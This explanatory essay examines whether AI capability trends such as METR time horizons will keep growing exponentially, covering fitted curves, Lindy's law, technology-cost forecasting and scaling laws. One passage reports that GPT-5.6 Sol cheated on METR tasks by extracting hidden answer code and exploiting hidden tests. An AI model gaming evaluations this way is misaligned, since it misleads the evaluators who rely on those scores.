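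METR has human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. Kwa's note cites a colleague's warning that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Other calculations give similar doubling times. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, also report a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, but they use METR's data and so would share any fault in it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* is a better check because it uses a different benchmark. It finds a doubling about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. Its weakness is that language models, not people, estimated how long the tasks would take a human.

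There is strong evidence that this measure has grown roughly exponentially for several years. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date) to the data up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse than an exponential. Whether an S-curve could fit is a separate question. The current doubling time is much less certain, and estimates from three to five months seem defensible.

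### Working a projection

If the trend continues, the time until the horizon reaches a target is d × log₂(target / h), where d is the doubling time and h is the current horizon.

Kwa and colleagues chose a target of 167 hours, which is a month of full-time work. They reasoned that a new employee starts to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as a person does. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The target is about 13.9 times as long, which is about 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9 ≈ 3.8). At 89 days per doubling, reaching it would take 338 days, until January 2027. At four months per doubling it would take until May 2027, and at 207 days until April 2028.

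The other rows of this table repeat the calculation from the two ends of the model's interval and from its 80% horizon, which was about 70 minutes.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days | At four months | At 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 5.3 hours (low end) | 5.0 | April 2027 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
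| 60.6 hours (high end) | 1.5 | June 2026 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| 70 minutes (80% horizon) | 7.2 | November 2027 | June 2028 | February 2030 |

When a projection starts from a single model, uncertainty about the starting point matters about as much as the choice of pace. Moving from the low end of the interval to the high end changes the projected date by ten months at the fastest pace and by two years at the slowest. Starting from the fitted line would give a steadier date because the line averages over many models. Opus 4.6's measured horizon may have been high by chance, since two competing models released within weeks of it had horizons about half as long.

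The projected date is between ten months and almost two years later if AI must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. This assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow equally fast, and Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time for each. People who disagree about when AI will "do a month of work" may simply have different success rates in mind.

The original paper's central estimate was mid-2029. Its range ends in mid-2031 according to the introduction and mid-2030 according to the discussion, though the paper allows for 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. Working back from mid-2029 at 207 days per doubling gives a horizon of under three hours for early 2026. Even the low end of Opus 4.6's interval is well above that, and the change in tasks is too small to explain the gap. So far, projections from the long-run trend have been too low.

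A METR researcher describes doing this in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of roughly five hours, and the long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making the forecasts, the researcher already found them much too conservative. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April with an estimate of 17.4 hours.

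Projecting from the fastest pace is also risky, because that pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* accepts the faster reading of the data since 2024 but forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Kwa and colleagues say most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and from the difference between their tasks and real work, but their published range includes neither.

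### Why the units matter

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index relies on item response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

The method jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along a logistic curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. If some models took both an easy benchmark and a hard one, Epoch can use their results to estimate how much harder the second is and place both on the same scale. It can then compare an old model that took only the easy benchmark with a new model that took only the hard one, so the index can continue after any one benchmark saturates.

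The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a model at 150 isn't 20% more capable than one at 125. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so the gain between them was about ten points a year. The best scores lie near a straight line, or perhaps two, since Epoch finds that the line got steeper in 2024.

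On METR's chart, the same step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a rise from 3.5 minutes to 214, a factor of about 61. This makes AI progress look explosive, though it looks steady on the other measure.

Linear growth in ability is compatible with exponential growth in time horizon. In METR's formula, an AI's chance of success depends on log₂ h, where h is its time horizon in hours, so log₂ h works as an ability score. If that score rises by the same amount every year, the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found a close match in METR's own data. They estimated an ability score for each AI without converting it into human time. After they stretched and shifted the scale to fit, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact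 match.

Whether a trend looks exponential therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it. A skeptic who says AI is improving linearly and a believer who says it is improving exponentially may be describing the same results in different units, and the choice of unit does not prove either of them wrong.

The choice of unit still matters because an hour of skilled work means something outside the test, so a claim that AI will handle 167-hour tasks by May 2027 can turn out false. Nobody knows what an AI with an ECI of 200 could do, so a forecast of that score would be hard to use. But a projection in hours assumes that the relationship between ability and hours stays the same for tasks longer than any METR has tried.

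Nguyen and Fithian examined how human time relates to difficulty for an AI within the existing range of tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same size on METR's chart.

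To test whether their curve is better, they hid a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the AI systems' results on the hidden tasks. They compared two versions of their approach with the better of two straight-line methods that METR had tried, and both versions beat it on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The gain came largely from AI systems of GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those estimates moved outside METR's original intervals. The methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems, so the recent end of the chart barely changes.

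None of this undermines the trend. METR's procedure estimates each horizon without using the release date, and Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth "entirely empirical" and write that "we do not challenge it here". If anything, their curve makes the later part of the record more impressive, because each doubling after the flat stretch required a larger gain in ability, yet the horizons did not grow more slowly.

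The flat stretch matters more as a warning about extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than today's. If tasks of 200 hours are barely harder than tasks of 40, for example, a modest improvement in the models could raise horizons from 40 hours to 200. If difficulty rises steeply with length, horizons could stall even while the models improve at the same rate as before.

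### Where the measurements run out

METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the suite "now nearly saturated", and since May METR has warned that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Mythos Preview's measurement was already above that. The projection table's June and August 2026 dates have passed, but these tasks can't show whether any AI had a 167-hour horizon by then.

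The earlier measurements also relied on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have trained for them, perhaps without meaning to.

With so few long tasks, small decisions change the result. In METR's analysis of Opus 4.6, excluding the tasks METR has published lowers the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR considers the scores legitimate. At a doubling time of four months, the lower figure would delay the projected date of a work-month horizon by about three months.

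In the second, odder example, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and with no very long tasks to constrain the other end, a shallow curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses at a shorter one. Because the measured horizon can fall when the model does better, the measure is near the end of its useful range.

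Cheating is another problem, and longer tasks alone would not fix it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests. The model's measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the runs in which it cheated.

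| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly shorter horizon than Opus 4.6 and was 3.9 doublings short of a work-month. If cheating counts as success, the model passed a work-month in June 2026. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

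METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge a single model, but if METR uses the trend to judge GPT-5.6 Sol, the model can't also serve as evidence that the trend has continued.

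## Can past data show whether progress will level off?

Nothing grows exponentially forever, and skeptics often reply to METR's chart that its line must bend at some point. Believers can accept that, so the two sides disagree mainly about when it will bend. If early signs came before a bend, people could look for them in existing measurements, without any theory of what makes AI improve.

### Why an early bend is hard to see

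The standard formula for a sigmoid is the logistic curve, on which a quantity L grows at this percentage rate:

growth rate = r × (1 − L/K)

- r is the growth rate when L is very small.
- K is the ceiling.

While L is a tiny fraction of K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. At 10% of the ceiling, the bracket is 0.9, so the growth rate is still 90% of its initial value. A quantity that initially doubled every seven months would then double every 7.8 months (7 / 0.9).

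| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with the start | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 7.1 months |
| 10% | 90% | 7.8 months |
| 25% | 75% | 9.3 months |
| 50% (the inflection point) | 50% | 14 months |

METR could not reliably detect a change in doubling time from 7 to 7.8 months, because its original 95% interval of 166 to 240 days (about 5.5 to 7.9 months) includes both values. That interval also draws on six years of models, whereas a recent slowdown would show up only in the latest ones.

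A single model's result is no more help, because its uncertainty can be much larger than the effect of an early slowdown. At 10% of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential it started on. METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, so a 10% shortfall would be about half an hour. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the interval around that estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

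The slowdown then arrives quickly. With an initial doubling time of seven months, the curve takes about 22 months to climb from 10% of the ceiling to 50%. Someone who extrapolated from the 10% point using the seven-month doubling time would have expected 90% by then.

Nobody can work out a curve's ceiling from its early part, either. Suppose AI has a time horizon of ten hours. The current doubling time is 7.8 months if the ceiling is 100 hours and 7.1 months if it is 1,000 hours, so a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the doubling time by only three weeks.

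### A plateau at four hours

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a paper from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, fits a sigmoid to METR's horizon estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The fit puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. METR had considered a sigmoid in its original paper, which used older data, but set it aside because the inflection point seemed to lie far in the future.

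Their curve is h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where h is the time horizon, d is the release date and σ is the logistic function from the previous section. The ceiling is γ, and the two δs set how steep the curve is and when it rises. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so this curve must level off at roughly four hours.

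The result depends heavily on the scale used to fit the curve. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, but Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizon itself, choosing the curve with the smallest average squared error. If a curve puts GPT-4's horizon at eight minutes when the estimate is four, the squared error is 16. If it also doubles GPT-5's horizon, from 137 minutes to 274, that squared error is 18,769, more than a thousand times as large. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally because each is one doubling.

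The shape of a fit to raw time therefore depends mostly on the last handful of models, and those from 2019 to 2023 have almost no effect. Measured in minutes, the recent models rose in a nearly straight line, which resembles the middle of a sigmoid. METR also measured these models least precisely. Its interval for GPT-4 is about five minutes wide and its interval for GPT-5 about six hours, but a raw fit gives a one-minute error the same weight for both, so logarithms suit these data better. The choice of scale probably explains much of why two teams fitted the same kind of curve and got opposite answers, though Ge and colleagues also had data on newer models.

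Their other model includes a reason for the plateau. It splits capability into two parts. One is base ability, which comes from training larger models on more data. The other is reasoning, meaning the ability to work through a problem step by step, which developers have trained into models since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The parts multiply:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Reasoning counts as zero for models not trained to reason. Multiplying makes sense because reasoning adds little to a model that knows nothing and a great deal to a good one. In the main version, base ability and reasoning each follow a sigmoid over time. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

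Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Such a product grows exponentially before the first inflection point. Its growth then slows as one sigmoid after another levels off, and after the last inflection point it is flat. On this view, the exponential on METR's chart is a series of separate breakthroughs, and it lasts only as long as new ones keep arriving.

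The theorem does not explain why METR's doubling time got shorter after 2024. Each sigmoid's percentage growth rate only falls, so the percentage growth rate of their product also only falls. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because reasoning enters it partway through.

To compare the candidates, Ge and colleagues calculated how far each curve was from METR's estimates.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
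|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 |

The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is also the only curve whose parameters Ge and colleagues chose to minimise that error. METR's exponential minimises the error in logarithms, and the two-part models maximise the probability of the AI systems' successes and failures on individual tasks. The last row shows how much the fitting method affects the result. That model becomes a plain exponential like METR's if its reasoning term shrinks to zero, so it could have had about the same error as METR's, yet its error is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair and that they scored every curve on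 the data they had fitted it to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit, which is a better test.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the month the paper came out, and METR now estimates the model's time horizon at 12 hours, three times the single sigmoid's ceiling. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Fox wrote that this measurement, though noisy, seemed to invalidate a recent argument against exponential progress.

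That was a little hasty, because METR had switched to its newer set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. If the ceiling rises by the same proportion, it is about six hours, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 60.6 hours). But in April, Claude Mythos Preview had an estimate of 17.4 hours and an interval starting at 8.5 hours, which makes a plateau at four or six hours very hard to defend.

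The two-part model's forecast is harder to judge. Mythos was well above it too, but Mythos was also above METR's long-run exponential, which the forecast tracks until July 2026. The two differ mainly after that date. The METR chart that Nguyen and Fithian reproduce ends with Mythos in May, and METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the chart can't show whether the plateau has begun.

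Ge and colleagues leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists earlier breakthroughs: modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The shrinking gaps of seven, five and two years may not mean that another will come soon, because people who draw up such lists remember small recent steps better than small old ones, and the gap before 2010 on the same list is 43 years.

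The Wharton paper's stated goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts", and it calls continued exponential growth plausible, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed forecast. It shows that changing the fitting method can move the inflection point from the distant future into the past. Its abstract goes further and claims that the data do not support exponential growth, which doesn't follow from finding another curve that also fits. The later conference version, *Position*, repeats the original goal but has a bolder subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

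### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a more careful statistical reanalysis posted online in early 2026, supports the modest version of the claim. It estimates AI ability and task difficulty together, as Epoch AI does for the ECI. In its model, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, plus a random amount for each task, because two one-hour tasks are rarely equally hard. It then fits four possible curves for how ability changes with release date.

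As before, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in hours. The table gives the average date at which each curve passes two horizons, with 95% intervals. (The AI Futures Project has used 125 years as a threshold for AI that can take over coding.)

| Shape of ability over time | Growth of the time horizon | Passes one month | Passes 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
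| Power law | Slower or faster than exponential | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| S-curve | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

(These dates are later than those for a work-month in the previous section. They fit a calendar month of about 730 hours better than a working month of 167.)

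All four shapes describe the past about equally well. They score nearly the same on predicting individual results left out of the fit and on calibration, the match between predicted and actual success rates. But their forecasts range from a horizon that reaches 125 years by the end of the decade to one that never reaches a month.

The S-curve here has a ceiling on ability, whereas the single sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted has a ceiling on hours. The S-curve fits as well as the alternatives even though the data include GPT-5.2, which came out after the last model in the Wharton data. So when a new model exceeds one proposed plateau, a skeptic can fit another with a higher ceiling. Unless the skeptic names a ceiling in advance, no new model could count as evidence against a plateau.

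A METR researcher objected that the reanalysis used only the newer data, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly steeper power law would fit better if older models, back to GPT-2, were included. The author added the older models, and the four scores were even closer together. The longer series has a visible kink, which no single smooth curve fits well.

The data give some information about whether progress is slowing. The power law can fit growth that is slower or faster than exponential, and its fitted exponent points to growth at least as fast as exponential. The fit therefore shows no sign of a gradual slowdown, though progress could still plateau abruptly after the last data point.

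If growth is exponential, the reanalysis gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1). Even at this faster pace, the start of a logistic slowdown could go unnoticed, since the doubling time would lengthen to only 4.8 months at 10% of the ceiling. The author warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human time for each task as known. A statistician who works with METR replied that he had heard of a check on some tasks that had both estimated and measured times, in which only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times.

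When several curves fit equally well, people choose between them based on their prior beliefs. The reanalysis states this directly: "Your priors rule here." A skeptic and a believer can both fit these data honestly and keep their original forecasts.

### How long do unexplained trends last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander proposes a default for people in this position. He grants that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects to assuming it will do so just when someone analyses it.

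Alexander gives examples of plateaus that forecasters predicted too early, and ranks the Wharton team's sigmoid first. For countries with falling birth rates, United Nations projections have repeatedly shown the decline levelling off, but the rates have kept falling, though Alexander thinks South Korea's may finally have levelled off last year. Year after year, official forecasts showed new solar installations levelling off, but installations kept growing.

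Alexander also gives an example of a trend that did level off, the airspeed record. It rose through several generations of technology, such as propellers and turbojets, as each reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. An engineer and an economist who understood the causes could have predicted the plateau. For trends whose causes people don't understand, he falls back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it already has.

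He counts seven years of rapid AI progress, from 2019, and calculates a 22% chance that the trend ends within two more. The figure can be derived in a few steps:

1. Assume that people are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction f of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
2. The trend is seven years old, so its total life is 7/f years.
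3. It ends within two more years if 7/f is less than 9, which means that f is greater than 7/9.
4. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22%.

A trend that has lasted *a* years has a *y*/(*a* + *y*) chance of ending within the next *y* years. For AI, this gives 42% within five years and 50% within seven. Alexander defines the end of a trend as a change of shape, so these numbers include the chance that progress speeds up, and the chance of levelling off would be somewhat lower.

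The derivation is sound, but it starts from the strong assumption that people are equally likely to ask at any point in a trend's life how long it will last. In practice, they ask once the trend has become expensive or frightening, which may be late in its life. The rule also fails wherever people know something about the process. For example, it implies that a 90-year-old has an even chance of reaching 180. Alexander accepts this limitation and offers the rule only for someone who distrusts every model of what drives AI.

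The start date is also a choice, and the answer depends on it. The table shows what the same formula gives for other start dates, as of May 2026.

| Starting point | Age of the trend | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, the earliest date Alexander considers | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, the date he uses | 7 years | 22% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 1.7 years | 55% |
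| March 2025, when METR published its chart | 1.2 years | 63% |

The third row is a problem for Alexander because he writes that a trend's age should be counted from when it last changed shape. Many believers suggest that progress sped up in 2024, and some of METR's figures support this. If it did, the present trend's median remaining time under Lindy's law is less than two years, although faster growth could follow.

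The last row allows for the fact that METR drew its chart because AI had already been improving for years. If progress had stalled in 2021, there would have been little to plot, and nobody would be asking how long it will continue. The years before people singled out the trend are therefore weak evidence that it will last. Counting all seven years overstates the evidence, but counting only the time since March 2025 understates it, because researchers were discussing AI's rapid progress well before then.

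Alexander concludes that anyone who predicts a plateau should either offer a model of what drives AI or explain why they reject Lindy's law. That is a reasonable demand of a skeptic who is sure that AI will level off within two years. But a believer who is sure that it won't also needs to justify that certainty, since by Alexander's own number, the chance that it will is better than one in five.

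His examples are also a poor sample. He picked cases in which forecasters predicted a plateau too early, and someone else could make a similar list of exponentials that people extrapolated too far. Estimating how often trends continue requires a set of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out.

### The record of other technologies

For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered every suitable record they could find of a technology's cost and production. The 62 records cover 10 to 39 years each, for technologies ranging from transistors to beer. They then tested six forecasting formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data before a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

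Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Of the formulas, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Many other technologies also improved exponentially, though more slowly than computers.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one formula to another. The most elaborate approaches did not forecast well. A formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. A two-part model of AI progress could also forecast badly, even though it fits METR's 15 data points closely.

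Errors were also larger for forecasts further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030.

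Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. They treat progress as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount (the drift) plus a random shock with a permanent effect. The usual straight-line fit instead assumes that costs return to the line after a bad year. Their forecasts therefore start from the latest data point rather than the fitted line, and on average they were more accurate, especially over short periods. With METR's data it is harder to choose between these starting points, because much of the scatter comes from measurement and doesn't last.

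For this model, the expected squared error of a forecast is:

s² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

- s is the typical size of a yearly shock.
- m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift.
- τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks.

The τ inside the last bracket comes from new shocks, which would accumulate even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year. This term shrinks as the historical record gets longer, but AI's record is short.

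Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. As a rule of thumb, a typical yearly shock was about three quarters of a typical year's improvement. Combining this ratio with the formula and seven years of data, about the span of METR's chart, gives a rough idea of how far off an AI forecast might be.

| Years ahead | Typical error, in years' worth of progress |
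|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.6 |

Five years could then easily bring anywhere from 2.3 to 7.7 years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the time horizon had been doubling every seven months, it would double about 4 to 13 more times, growing by a factor of between about 15 and almost 10,000. This is only an illustration, because its shocks are based on the costs of products like memory chips and plastics, and AI progress may vary less or more than those costs did.

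The record moderately supports extrapolation. Some of the technologies changed course abruptly, and Farmer and Lafond included the resulting errors in their results, but such breaks were not common or large enough to make the forecasts useless. For solar panels, they estimated only about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be as high as in 2013. Experts have not always done better. For decades, their forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three.

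But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept only the 53 that had clearly improved over their whole record. Nuclear power, which became more expensive, was one of the 13 they dropped. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop, so the test makes extrapolation look more reliable than it would have been in practice. Farmer and Lafond also had 34 years of solar prices, almost five times as many years as METR's chart covers.

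Even a good forecasting record can't show how much of AI's improvement would continue if spending levelled off, because AI has improved while developers spent more and more on it. Forecasts of technology costs have a similar problem. Moore's law implies that costs keep falling as time passes, while Wright's law implies that they fall only as people keep producing more. Nagy and colleagues found that the two laws do almost equally well because production has usually grown exponentially, and when it does, they give the same forecast. In a follow-up test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again did only slightly better, and the two laws' errors were mostly similar in direction and size. Their forecasts would differ if production stopped growing so fast.

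## What drives the trend, and what could stop it?

Wright's law ties a technology's progress to how much of it people produce, and AI's progress may depend on its inputs in a similar way. The main input is compute, the calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Developers also need data, money, electricity, chips and better methods. If these inputs grow more slowly, capability probably will too, and anyone tracking them could see a slowdown coming before it appeared on METR's chart.

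### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They measure its error on a test text by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

To find out what lowers the loss, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The loss followed a simple curve:

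L = (C_c / C)^0.050

- L is the loss.
- C is the compute used for training, if developers divide it in the best way between a larger model and more data.
- C_c is a constant fitted to the results.

Researchers call a fitted formula like this a scaling law. With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a drop of only 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

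The formula held while compute grew by a factor of a hundred million. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from it at the upper end, though they noted that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero. The formula's exact numbers are now out of date, and the later research behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model found that returns diminish somewhat faster.

Scaling up compute also requires more data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text, and that enlarging only the model or only the dataset soon brings much smaller gains.

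Nothing guarantees that the pattern will continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaling laws empirical regularities that may break down at scales nobody has tried. It adds that these laws predict technical measures rather than value to users. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although the model had improved about as much as scaling laws implied.

### One formula, two readings

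The philosopher Toby Ord describes both readings of these laws in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew that fast. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, an approach that needed 70 times the resources for each visible improvement would count as a failure.

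Believers start from the same formula but look at progress per year. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute had been growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together, these make effective compute grow twelvefold a year. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes about 5.6 years, and the loss falls by about 12% every year. Returns diminish steeply, but progress per year is steady because the inputs grow exponentially. Skeptics and believers can both accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about how long anyone can keep multiplying the inputs.

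A small fall in loss can also accompany a large gain in capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family are trained with nearly the same methods. Over a range of about four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor. The time horizon of OpenAI's leading models, which also benefited from better methods, has grown since 2018 at nearly the same rate as the compute used for research and training.

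So returns that look very poor when measured in loss look close to proportional when measured in hours of human work. But two families of models are thin evidence, and the largest models compared fell somewhat below the line. Whitfill and colleagues think this may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text.

### How fast are the inputs growing?

Most public data on AI's inputs comes from Epoch AI. This table draws on *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's list of findings up to November 2026, and on estimates for training runs by Epoch AI's researchers.

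| Input | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times, up to 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times since 2024 (about 6 times in 2023) |
| Record computing capacity of a single data centre | 3.3 times since August 2024 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |

The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Developers managed this partly by training for longer and partly by using a larger share of the world's chips, and both have limits. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, so their combined share can grow at most three- to fivefold. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's grows 2.5 times, they would be using all of it in about 2.5 to 3.5 years, and after that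 their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

Epoch AI reports hints that chip supply itself has been slowing further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Each AI chip also needs stacks of very fast memory that only a few companies make, so a memory shortage can limit supply even when factories could produce more processors.

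Money is a nearer constraint for some of the builders. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up 77% from $410 billion. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of those four companies plus Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can cover such a gap from savings, or by borrowing or selling shares, which makes them depend on lenders and investors who can change their minds. The AI developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

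Electricity has not stopped the build-out so far. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. By July, Epoch AI estimated the figure at tens of gigawatts. Supplying a single enormous site is a separate problem, but it has not stopped builders either. Epoch AI finds that the capacity record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since xAI's Colossus 1 opened in 2024.

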